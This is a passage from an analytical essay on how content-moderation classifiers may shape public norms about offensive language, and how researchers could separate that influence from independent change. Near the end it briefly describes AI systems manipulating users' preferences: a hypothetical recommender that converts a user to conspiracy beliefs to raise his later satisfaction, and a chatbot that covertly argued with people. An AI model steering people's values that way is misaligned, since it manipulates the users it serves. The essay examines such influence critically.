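| 1 | 43.0% | 42.7% | 43.0% |
| 2 | 45.9% | 45.3% | 45.9% |
| 3 | 48.6% | 48.0% | 48.6% |
| 4 | 51.1% | 50.6% | 51.1% |
| 5 | 53.6% | 53.3% | 53.6% |
| 6 | 55.9% | 55.9% | 55.9% |
| 6, without the classifier | 46.0% | 55.9% | 64.0% |

Collecting labels every year would hardly help, because the figures with and without the classifier's influence never differ by more than about 0.6 points, and a survey of 1,500 people has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. Even perfect yearly figures wouldn't be enough to identify the classifier's influence, since independent change can slow down by itself and produce the same curve.

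The last column matches the first in every year, although the classifier has the opposite effect. In the last column, the site leaves the remark up, as if only 20% of people minded it, while opinion turns against it by 4 points a year for other reasons. Without the classifier, 64% of people would have objected by the sixth year, so the classifier reduced the rise by 8 points.

Researchers could rule out one of these two explanations if they knew whether the site had hidden the remark or left it up. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe research that treats the effects of predictions as something that can be worked out from past data only if the predictions were recorded. Rescoring old remarks with a later version of Perspective doesn't replace those records. Even with good records, m is partly a guess, because a site's decision to hide a remark or leave it up doesn't correspond to an exact percentage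 of people.

### The missing distribution

The theory of performative prediction describes the same problem in general terms. Fybish and Susnjak use a distribution map, D(θ), to give the data that emerge once someone deploys a model with parameters θ. For a news site, the data are the remarks people write and how people judge them. N is the part of these data that gives the chance that a randomly chosen person objects to a particular remark.

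The classifier's effect on N is the difference between N under D(θ) and N under the distribution that would have emerged without the classifier. All of the site's labels come from D(θ), so collecting more of them makes the estimate of N with the classifier more precise but gives no information about what N would have been without it.

*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) sorts changes in data by their causes. In this scheme, a classifier's new influence on readers would be a structural change, because it adds a cause of their judgements. If readers lost patience with sarcasm for other reasons, that would be a change in how existing causes work. Barboza and colleagues warn that changes with different causes can be indistinguishable in the data. The kinds of change they simulated left different patterns, but the researchers had chosen the causes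 themselves.

Unmeasured causes make the problem harder. Barboza and colleagues give the example of a treatment that doctors use mostly for severely ill patients. If the proportion of severe cases changes, the statistical link between treatment and recovery changes too, even though the treatment works as well as before. Researchers can't detect this from observation alone unless someone recorded how ill the patients were. Similarly, if a heavily moderated site attracted older users, moderation could seem to have made its users stricter.

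### Switching a classifier's decisions on purpose

Researchers can learn more by changing what the classifier does. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, propose a test that works this way. A news site could run it as follows:

1. Divide incoming comments into groups by a feature such as length, so that short comments form one group and long ones another.
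2. Ignore the classifier for a fixed number of comments. Treat every short comment as toxic and every long one as acceptable, whatever they contain.
3. Swap the treatment, so that long comments count as toxic and short ones as acceptable. Keep swapping after every block of the same size.
4. Compare the beginning and end of each block to see which kinds of comment became more or less common.
5. Take the comments that really are toxic and compare what happened after the site treated them correctly with what happened after it treated them wrongly. Do the same for acceptable comments. If a statistical test finds a difference, the site's decisions are influencing what people write.

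The test separates the site's influence from independent change by switching between hiding toxic comments and displaying them. Suppose toxic comments fall by 3% during blocks when the site hides them and by 1% during blocks when it displays them. Independent change could explain a 1% fall in both cases, but not the further 2 percentage points when the site hides them.

Gower-Winter and colleagues tried the test on simulated streams of 100,000 items, usually swapping after every 1,000. It detected influence more reliably when the influence was stronger and the blocks were longer. It also raised a false alarm in up to 20% of the runs without influence. They call this result promising, but they used a significance level of 0.01, which should give a false alarm about 1% of the time for each class of item.

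They also tested two standard tools for detecting changes in data. One, which checks for a rising error rate, missed the model's influence in every simulation because that influence didn't make the model less accurate. The other often detected a change but couldn't show whether the model had caused it.

Moderation meets few of the test's conditions. The biggest problem is that the test measures how often different kinds of item appear, while the correct label for each item stays the same. It could show that people write fewer put-downs, but not that they find put-downs more offensive. To measure how offensive people find them, researchers would need new raters to judge the same remarks at the end of every block.

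Those judgements would probably change too slowly. With the figures in the first example, a week of moderation raises N by 0.04 percentage points. The site would need blocks lasting years, and a scandal or a new law could change opinion partway through one. Gower-Winter and colleagues found that their test became much less reliable when sudden outside changes came more often than the swaps. A judgement formed during one block might also persist into the next, which would hide the difference between the blocks.

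The test also failed on credit card data in which only 0.17% of the items belonged to the rarer class. Offensive content was about as rare in the second Nextdoor trial.

The test also has to run before the model's influence settles. When Gower-Winter and colleagues gave a quarter of the items to an ordinary classifier instead of the test, detection became noticeably worse, because the classifier soon pushed the data into a stable state with little change left to detect. Perspective has been in use since 2017, so some of its effects may have settled years ago.

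A real site would also have to display some threats and hide some harmless comments on purpose. Gower-Winter and colleagues accept that this may be unethical, in which case researchers would need another method. A site could reverse its decisions only on borderline remarks, where either decision is defensible, but it would then learn nothing about severe ones.

Nobody has yet tried the test on data where a model's real influence was known. Gower-Winter and colleagues added the influence artificially to the credit card data and two other real datasets. Makowski, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2025), in *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks*, say they know of no public dataset with known performative effects. They also found that retraining a model changes its effects. In their simulation with loan data, ten rounds of influence moved the data about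 18% further from the starting point when they retrained the model every round than when they didn't retrain it. If a site has used several versions of a classifier, m may therefore have been different under each one, and perhaps b too.

Even a successful test would show only that a classifier has some influence, not whether it caused 10 of the 16 points or two.

### Comparing people, sites and remarks

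To estimate the effect, researchers need people or remarks that the classifier affected less. Random assignment is the most reliable way to get them. A platform could filter remarks for a randomly chosen half of its users and ask both halves to judge the same remarks six years later. With the figures in the first example, 56% of users with filtering and 46% of those without it would object. About 400 raters from each half would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

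A trial that began today might find a much smaller effect, because participants would already have spent years on moderated platforms. If N is already 0.56, the classifier adds only 1.2 points in the next year, and detecting that would take about 27,000 people in each group. The trial would also measure the effect of further moderation, not of the moderation people had already experienced.

The main problem with a randomized trial is spillover, where people in the unfiltered group pick up the effect from people in the filtered group. This is likely whenever filtering has an effect, because a norm is a shared expectation. Suppose 40% of each group objects at first. Filtering raises that share by 10 points in the filtered group, and spillover raises it by 4 points in the unfiltered group. Independent change adds 6 points to both. The share who object is then 56% in the filtered group and 50%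 in the unfiltered group, a difference of 6 points. Researchers would attribute 6 points of the filtered group's 16-point rise to the classifier and 10 to independent change, when the classifier actually caused 10 and independent change caused 6.

If researchers knew that the filter's effect on the unfiltered group was 40% as large as on the filtered group, they could divide the 6-point difference between the groups by 0.6 to recover the full 10 points. They could estimate that percentage by filtering half of the users in some towns and nobody in others. In the example, 46% of people would object in towns without a filter, while 50% of the unfiltered people would object in the half-filtered towns. The 4-point difference is the spillover. Nextdoor, which groups its members by neighbourhood, could run such a trial, although people also talk to friends in other towns.

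If similar sites introduce a classifier in different years, researchers can compare them without running an experiment, by checking whether judgements change at each site soon after its launch. The main weakness is that sites choose their own launch dates, and a site may launch a classifier because its users have already become less tolerant.

Researchers can also get a classifier's effect wrong by comparing a site that has just launched one with a site that already had one. Suppose two sites follow the equation from 40%, but one launches its classifier three years after the other. In the later site's first year with a classifier, the share who object rises by 2.9 points, 1.9 of which come from the classifier. The share at the earlier site rises by 2.6 points that same year, so the comparison would put the effect of the new launch at only 0.3 points. To estimate what would have happened without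 a classifier, researchers need to use sites that have not yet launched one.

A threshold can provide a comparison within a single site. A classifier calculates its scores from the text, so remarks with high scores tend to be ones people would find offensive anyway. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* shows that recorded predictions are therefore not enough, in general, to isolate their effect. A sudden jump in the prediction can make it possible to isolate that effect. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used a jump in their Facebook study, comparing nearly identical comments just above and just below the deletion threshold.

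Comparing remarks just below a deletion threshold with those just above it works well for studying how a single deletion affects the people close to it, but not for studying norms. The readers of the first group and the would-be readers of the second have spent years on the same filtered site, so the comparison could show no effect even if filtering had made all of them stricter. The underlying theory also assumes, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, that predictions change outcomes but not the features of each item. That assumption fails when people disguise insults to stay below the threshold.

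Places and languages that have had little automated moderation, perhaps because classifiers handle the local language badly, can serve as a comparison, but they also differ in many other ways, including politics, law and religion. Even within one country, groups can differ widely. In the 2025 survey by the Broadcasting Standards Authority, 75% of Pacific people in New Zealand found one ethnic slur totally or fairly unacceptable on television and radio, compared with 49% of Asian New Zealanders. That 26-point gap is more than twice the 10-point effect in the example. Comparing changes over time removes constant differences between groups, but it only helps if both groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate. A remark may also lose or gain force in translation.

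Raters with little exposure to moderation are also an imperfect comparison group, because they tend to be older, and age and sex are strongly related to judgements of offensive language. In the New Zealand survey, 89% of women aged 60 or over objected to a slur for disabled people, compared with 53% of men aged 40 to 59. If the raters with little exposure were mostly older women, moderation could seem to make people more tolerant even if it had no effect. These raters also live among people who use moderated platforms, so moderation can affect them indirectly.

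Fixed anchor items are remarks that researchers show in every round with the same context and question, so changes in what people write can't affect the results. Their main weakness is that a remark's meaning can change between rounds. Researchers also can't use them to tell why judgements changed, unless they chose the items with the classifier in mind.

One way to separate the models' influence from independent change is to use the classifier's mistakes. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* notes that inaccurate predictions can help identify a model's effect. Claude Haiku's tendency to flag the word "you" would be a useful mistake here.

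Suppose a site had used Haiku for six years, and that at the start 10% of people found each of two harmless remarks offensive, one with "you" and one without. Haiku flagged 51% of harmless comments that used the word often and 12% of those that didn't use it, so m is 0.51 for the first remark and 0.12 for the second. With b and e unchanged, 26% of people would end up objecting to the first remark and 16% to the second. Public debate seldom turns people against the word "you", so the 10-point gap would be good evidence of the classifier's influence.

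Researchers would need one group of raters to choose the remarks and another to measure the starting point. Otherwise they might choose remarks that had received unusually low ratings by chance, and those ratings would probably rise in the next round anyway. The gap could also be misleading if something other than the models, such as years of aggressive advertising, had made people resent being addressed directly.

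### When companies follow public opinion

A classifier and public opinion can move together because the company adjusts the classifier to suit the public. This is reverse causation, and it can happen without a deliberate decision. If a site retrains its classifier every year on new labels, m will follow N even if the classifier influences no one.

Broadcasting regulators openly follow public opinion. New Zealand's Broadcasting Standards Authority says that it and the country's broadcasters use its surveys to keep decisions and programmes in line with community attitudes. Ofcom said in 2016 that its research would help inform its investigations of programmes. Technology companies have similar reasons to avoid rules that many users dislike, as Mark Zuckerberg's defence of Meta's rule change suggested.

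Reverse causation can make a change in rules appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose the share of people who object to sarcasm is rising by 2 points a year in one country and by 1 point a year in another. A platform notices and tightens its rules only in the first country. After six years, the share has risen by 12 points there and by 6 points in the other country. A researcher who compared the two countries would attribute the 6-point difference to the new rules, even if they had no influence. Surveys from before the change would reveal the mistake, because they would show the share already rising faster in the first country.

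The order of events is weaker evidence. If stricter judgements always came before stricter moderation, the classifier would probably be following opinion. But moderation can come first without influencing opinion, because a company may act on its own polls or on early complaints before researchers detect the change.

The public and the classifier can also influence each other. Suppose N would rise by 2.65 points a year without the classifier, and the site sets m each year to the previous year's N. The classifier is then always a little more lenient than the public. If b is 0.05, the classifier slows the rise by about 0.1 points a year. If the site never updated the classifier, it would slow the rise more each year as public opinion moved further from the classifier's standard.

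Researchers can avoid reverse causation by looking for changes in moderation that are unrelated to public opinion, such as a software fault that switches a filter off for several months. Perspective's closure at the end of 2026 may be another. Google, not the sites that use the tool, chose the date, and its stated reasons were unrelated to what people find offensive. Researchers could collect labels before and after the closure from users of sites that relied on Perspective and of similar sites that didn't. If the sites replaced Perspective immediately, the results would show the effect of changing classifiers, not of having none. Staff moderators would be a more informative replacement, but few large sites could afford them.

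### Trends that predate the classifiers

Older trends give some idea of how much people's views might have changed without the models. In *Concept Creep* (2016), published the year before Perspective launched, the psychologist Nick Haslam argued that psychology's concepts of harm had been expanding for decades to cover new kinds of situation and milder cases. Researchers once defined bullying as repeated, deliberate aggression by a more powerful child. They later applied the word to adults at work, and to acts that happened only once or weren't intended as bullying.

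If the public's idea of offensiveness had been expanding in the same way, some of the rise in new labels would have happened without classifiers. But Haslam traced how psychologists used their terms, not how the public rated remarks, so concept creep suggests the direction of e but not its size in points a year. Concept creep also concerns harm, and swearing can offend people without harming anyone.

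The table uses repeated surveys by the Broadcasting Standards Authority to show how many New Zealanders considered a word or phrase totally unacceptable on television and radio. The last column extends the 2013–2018 trend in a straight line.

| Word or phrase | 2013 | 2018 | 2021 | 2025 | 2025 if the 2013–2018 trend had continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest racial slur on the list | 61% | 62% | 65% | 70% | 63% |
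| Slur for gay men | 46% | 49% | 53% | 59% | 53% |
| Slur for people with intellectual disabilities | 39% | 43% | 45% | 51% | 49% |
| "Bitch" | 20% | 25% | 29% | 32% | 32% |
| The F-word | 43% | 39% | 37% | 38% | 33% |
| Blasphemy combined with the F-word | 64% | 55% | 46% | 53% | 42% |

Between 2013 and 2018, people became less tolerant of slurs and more tolerant of swearing and blasphemy. After that, objections to the racial slur and the slur for gay men grew faster, and in 2025 both were 6 or 7 points above the earlier trend. The 2025 figure for "bitch" matches the earlier trend exactly.

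Sampling error alone could explain the extra 6 or 7 points, so they may not reflect the models' influence. Each survey covered about 1,500 people, and extending a five-year trend for another seven years magnifies its errors, which leaves a margin of about 7 points either way. Only the gap for blasphemy, at 11 points, is clearly larger. Rules against hateful speech probably didn't cause that gap, because a blasphemous exclamation doesn't attack anyone. The baseline also isn't free of AI, because classifiers were already in use by 2018. Platforms had word filters and human moderators long before that.

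Going further back doesn't give a cleaner baseline. A blog post, *taking less offence revisited* (2013), reports that New Zealanders became considerably more tolerant of strong language between 1999 and 2009. But the Broadcasting Standards Authority's *What Not to Swear* (2013) explains that interviewers questioned people face to face in 1999 and 2005, while the later surveys were online. People may be more, or less, willing to tell an interviewer that they object to a word than to say so in an online survey, so some of the apparent change could come from the new method. Between the two online surveys, in 2009 and 2013, views on some of the most offensive words softened by only 1 to 5 points.

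The published figures also need checking. In the 2013 report, 70% of people object to the strongest misogynistic word in a television drama after 8.30pm, but the 2025 report gives 79% for the same year and situation. The 2025 report leaves out people who didn't know a word, but this word is so familiar that leaving them out can hardly explain the difference. In the same report's table on news presenters, the share objecting to the word rises from 63% in 2018 to 81% in 2021, but the older columns appear to repeat the answers to a different question. Taken at face value, that 18-point rise would be a larger change in norms than the 10-point effect in the example.

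The UK public ranked the strongest racial slur eleventh among severe words in 1998 and fifth in 2000, while the top three words hardly changed. These rankings come from *Delete Expletives?*, a study by three broadcasting bodies and the Advertising Standards Authority, as described by the trade news site 4rfv. Attitudes to racist language were therefore hardening well before classifiers or large social networks existed.

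Later UK surveys suggest the same pattern continued. In Ofcom's *Public attitudes towards offensive language on TV and radio revealed* (2021), audiences were more relaxed about most swearing, especially if a broadcaster apologised for an accident, and more concerned about discriminatory language. Ofcom's 2026 survey found much the same. Ofcom reported that participants often said they heard swearing in daily life and had become used to it. That explanation doesn't involve moderation.

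The UK results are hard to turn into a yearly rate. Participants in the 2026 report felt that society had become less tolerant of discriminatory language, but this describes the norm they perceived, not a measured change in their own ratings. Even if the rating method had not changed, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 6 points for a single word because the 2021 sample was small.

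In the surveys, e does differ between kinds of language. From 2013 to 2018, the share of New Zealanders who considered the slur for gay men totally unacceptable rose by 0.6 points a year, while the share for the F-word fell by 0.8 points a year. For a sarcastic remark like the zinger, researchers would have to use the trend for one of these other kinds of language. Over the nine years of the zinger example, the choice between these two trends would change the baseline by about 13 points.

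## Whether a norm shaped by models is less genuine

Even if researchers could measure the models' share of a change in a norm, subtracting it wouldn't isolate the real moral change. In the original zinger example, the classifier caused 15 points of the rise in objections, but that doesn't show whether the extra objectors are right about the zinger. They may also not mind it themselves and only know that the site discourages it.

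### Causes and reasons

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from. The standard example is the chemist August Kekulé, who came to believe that the benzene molecule is a ring after dreaming of a snake eating its own tail. Kekulé later confirmed the idea by experiment, so pointing to the dream could not refute it. McBrayer (2018), in *The Epistemology of Genealogies*, uses the story to separate two meanings of "because". The dream caused Kekulé's belief, and the experiments were the reason for it. Similarly, a reader might first notice sarcasm because a filter has made it rare, and then object to it because put-downs drive newcomers away.

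McBrayer argues that origins are sometimes relevant. Suppose a driver believes the tank is full because the fuel gauge reads "full", then learns that the wire between the tank and the gauge has been cut. The needle's position no longer depends on the fuel level, so the driver has lost the reason for thinking the tank is full. The driver would have a reason to think it is empty only if the gauge worked backwards.

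People often judge a remark offensive mainly because it feels offensive. If range-frequency theory is right, a filter that removes harsher remarks can make a mild remark feel worse, even if the remark does little harm. People who learn this should trust the feeling less. But those who object because put-downs drive newcomers away can keep their objection, since that evidence doesn't come from the filter.

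The doubt about whether a norm is genuine also applies to people's earlier tolerance. Before the filter, they read the same remarks among insults and threats, which may have dulled their reactions. Showing that filtering made them stricter doesn't show which of the two judgements was distorted.

Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, proposes that people should lose confidence in a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. In one of Vavova's examples, participants in an experiment read data on pet therapy and find it convincing. They then learn that half of them had first watched a video with hidden cues that biased how they read the data, so each participant has a 50% chance of having been biased. They can't dismiss this worry by replying that pet therapy works, because that is the belief in doubt.

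Assuming the classifier made nobody more lenient, 15 of the 60 people in every 100 who object to the zinger do so because of the classifier, so each objector has a one in four chance of being among them. That isn't the same as a one in four chance of being wrong, because the hidden cues were designed to distort people's judgement and a filter may not distort it at all. A known fault in the classifier would be a better reason for doubt. For example, Claude Haiku tends to flag the word "you", so if people on a site it moderated came to find harmless comments with that word rude, they would have good reason to reconsider.

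These arguments assume that a judgement of offensiveness can be mistaken. That is plausible for a remark that degrades someone, but less so for a breach of etiquette. If nearly everyone on a forum takes a blunt reply as an insult, it is insulting there, whatever made them see it that way. People can still ask whether the forum would be better without that convention.

### Courts, legislatures and schools

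Institutions have always influenced norms, often on purpose. Sunstein (1996), in *On the Expressive Function of Law*, examines the use of law to make statements as well as to control behaviour directly. Sunstein accepts a range of legal efforts to change norms as legitimate, but argues that legislators should not enact a statement that has bad consequences, however noble it seems. By that standard, whether a platform should ban a slur would depend on the ban's effects, including whether it silenced people describing abuse they had suffered.

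A law can change a norm without changing what anyone values. *Expressive Law and Economics* (1998) describes how a legal statement can move a group from one stable set of norms to another. For example, 70% of a forum's members might dislike mockery but say nothing because each thinks the others enjoy it. A published rule could show them that others dislike it too, and they might start to object openly. The new norm would have been caused by an outside institution, but it would match members' views better than the old one did. The paper adds that law can lead people to adopt a norm as a moral commitment, so that breaking it makes them feel bad.

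The best-known test of this kind of influence is Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck's research, described earlier, on the US Supreme Court's same-sex marriage ruling. Their experiment, which involved more than 1,600 people according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*, changed both perceived norms and personal attitudes. *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* found that only perceived norms changed after the real ruling.

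The survey that tracked people through the ruling ended four weeks after it, according to Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?*, so it can't show whether attitudes changed later. But Kreitzer, Hamilton and Tolbert interviewed the same Iowans by telephone before and after their state's supreme court legalised same-sex marriage, and found that the court's signal pressured some of them to change their attitudes. Some may have changed only what they were willing to tell an interviewer.

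The McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S* describes research that found anti-gay bias fell more sharply in states that passed same-sex marriage laws locally, and rose after 2015 in states that had not. Local laws may have persuaded people, or legislators may have acted where attitudes were already changing fastest.

If influence alone made a norm less genuine, hardly any norm would count as genuine. Few people would call support for same-sex marriage fake because a court had encouraged it. Kanwal and Tran (2026) similarly point out in *Constructive Alignment* that schools try to teach fairness and tolerance, and that public health programmes try to change attitudes to smoking.

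### What may be different about models

A court publishes its reasons, and people can argue about them with friends before deciding what they think. Nadler (2017), in *Expressive Law, Social Norms, and Social Groups*, argues that law's influence usually depends on this kind of group life, including people's loyalty to particular groups. Visible moderation allows some of this discussion, but users of a hidden filter don't know there is anything to discuss. Newspaper editors also leave things out without saying so, but readers know they do this and can buy a different paper.

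The number of independent decision-makers matters too. If a thousand editors have different blind spots, many of their mistakes will cancel out. When many platforms use the same classifier with the same threshold, its mistakes push all their users in the same direction. AI developers also used the Perspective classifier, so the way it scores toxicity could affect people through both platforms and assistants.

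Uniform influence is also harder to notice. Vavova discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who realised that people who studied at Oxford tended to accept a philosophical distinction that people who studied at Harvard tended to reject, though both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen began to doubt his belief in the distinction only because the two universities differed, and nobody would have seen the pattern if everyone had studied at Oxford.

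Developers also face a difficulty when they use people's later opinions to decide whether a model has served them well. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse cases where an AI system's actions can change the preferences by which people judge it. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. By Bob's original preferences, the first exposure is worth −100, but it turns him into a believer who values each later one at +100. After three exposures the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximises Bob's total satisfaction, measured by his preferences at the time of each exposure, will convert him.

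A reader who once enjoyed sarcasm might come to approve of the filter that put them off sarcasm. Retraining the system on the reader's new preferences wouldn't help, because the reader would now ask for more filtering. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to define what an AI system should aim for, and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. The most cautious, "unambiguous desirability", allows a system to act only if every version of the person that could result would consider the outcome at least as good as doing nothing. A filter would fail this test if one possible version of the reader preferred the site unfiltered.

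Kanwal and Tran object that such a rule would often recommend doing nothing, and that influence on preferences is natural, unavoidable and not bad in itself. They would limit influence instead of trying to eliminate it. Their objection is stronger for education and therapy, where changing people is often the point, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. It is weaker for a hidden comment filter, since readers never asked the site to change their sense of humour.

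Models can also keep a norm from changing. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study assistants that pull users towards a stored record of their own past values. Leaving out random variation and the influence of other people, their equations are:

yearly change in V = w(E − V) + α(M − V)

yearly change in M = λ(V − M)

V stands for the user's values and M for the assistant's record of them. E is the set of values that would best suit current circumstances. The weight w is how strongly the user learns, α is how strongly the assistant pulls, and λ is how fast the record updates. The assistant's pull has the same form as the classifier's in the previous section, except that it is toward the user's past values instead of a site's standard.

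Suppose E moves by 1 point a year and users close 20% of the gap between their values and E each year (w = 0.2). Without an assistant, they settle 5 points behind. An assistant pulls the user 20% of the way back toward its record each year (α = 0.2), and the record closes 10% of its own gap to the user (λ = 0.1). The record then trails the user by 10 points, so the assistant pulls the user back by 2 points a year. To keep up with E, the user has to move 3 points a year toward it before that pull, which requires a gap of 15 points. If the record updates faster (λ = 0.5), the gap is only 7 points. If the record never updates, the user's values move at half the speed of E and fall further behind every year.

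These results follow from the equations, not from measurements of real users. The model also assumes that some set of values fits the times best, although Tomašev and colleagues accept that resisting social change can be a moral necessity. Still, the example shows why an unchanged norm isn't automatically more authentic than a changed one. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones.

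Developers face this question whenever they collect new labels of what people find offensive. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests that an AI system should follow legitimate changes in people's moral preferences but might ignore illegitimate ones. That requires knowing how the preferences changed, but a label records only the resulting judgment. If a site tests its classifier against people whose views the classifier has shaped, high agreement is poor evidence that the classifier was right, because the classifier may have caused the agreement.

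### Four tests, applied to a slur and a blunt reply

A hypothetical site hides every use of a slur for gay men, including friendly uses by gay men. It also offers a writing assistant that softens every disagreement, so a plain "That's wrong" becomes rare. Some years later, more users object to both the slur and blunt replies. The table gives four possible tests of whether the new norms are genuine, with guesses at the results.

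| Test | Objecting to the slur | Objecting to "That's wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Do people endorse the norm after reflection? | Probably | Some would decide they had just got used to softer replies |
| Does it persist once the influence stops? | Probably | It may fade as blunt replies return |
| Can people give reasons that don't cite the rule? | Yes, the word treats being gay as shameful | Few, beyond saying that people here expect politeness |
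| Do those affected agree? | On hostile uses, probably; on friendly ones, many may not | Recipients may, but people who write bluntly may not |

Reflection is only useful if people know what may have influenced them. Researchers could tell users about the filter and the writing assistant, present arguments on both sides and then ask for their opinions again. Kanwal and Tran propose a similar requirement, that a person's dissatisfaction with the whole course of events, judged by their final preferences, should stay below a set limit. But the AI system may have shaped those preferences, the problem Carroll and colleagues identified with Bob, so Kanwal and Tran add other limits, including limits on manipulation. Researchers could also ask people who had never used the site to consider the same arguments.

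How long a norm lasts can be a misleading sign of whether it is genuine. In the study by Teng and colleagues, people's moral ratings still differed two weeks after a chatbot had covertly argued with them, but even a lasting change like that could result from manipulation. People who grew used to the slur after the filter was gone might have become desensitized, which wouldn't show that their earlier objection was false. It is also normal for etiquette to fade. People stop greeting strangers when nobody greets them back, but the greeting was a real courtesy while the custom lasted.

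Asking for reasons works better for the slur than for the blunt reply. A user who can explain how the word degrades gay men has a reason that would still apply if the site closed, even if the explanation first came from an assistant's refusal. With etiquette, "people here expect it" is a good reason, because ignoring a shared expectation can itself show disrespect. Requiring a further reason would rule out many ordinary manners that nobody considers fake.

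The views of those affected reveal a problem with the slur norm that the other tests could miss. Most users might reflect, give good reasons and still object to every use of the word, while gay men who use it among friends saw the rule itself as an insult. Their disagreement would count against objecting to every use, though not against objecting to hostile ones. Agreement among those affected isn't decisive either. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholarship which holds that preferences formed under inequality can't be taken at face value, so a man who has put up with the slur all his life may tolerate it only because he had little choice.

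The people affected by a norm against blunt replies include everyone who has to write differently because of it. Someone writing in a second language, or from a culture where "That's wrong" is ordinary, may now seem rude even though their writing hasn't changed. If these people think calmer discussions are worth adopting the softer convention, it hardly matters that software started it. If they don't, other users' sincere preference for politeness isn't enough to justify the burden on them.
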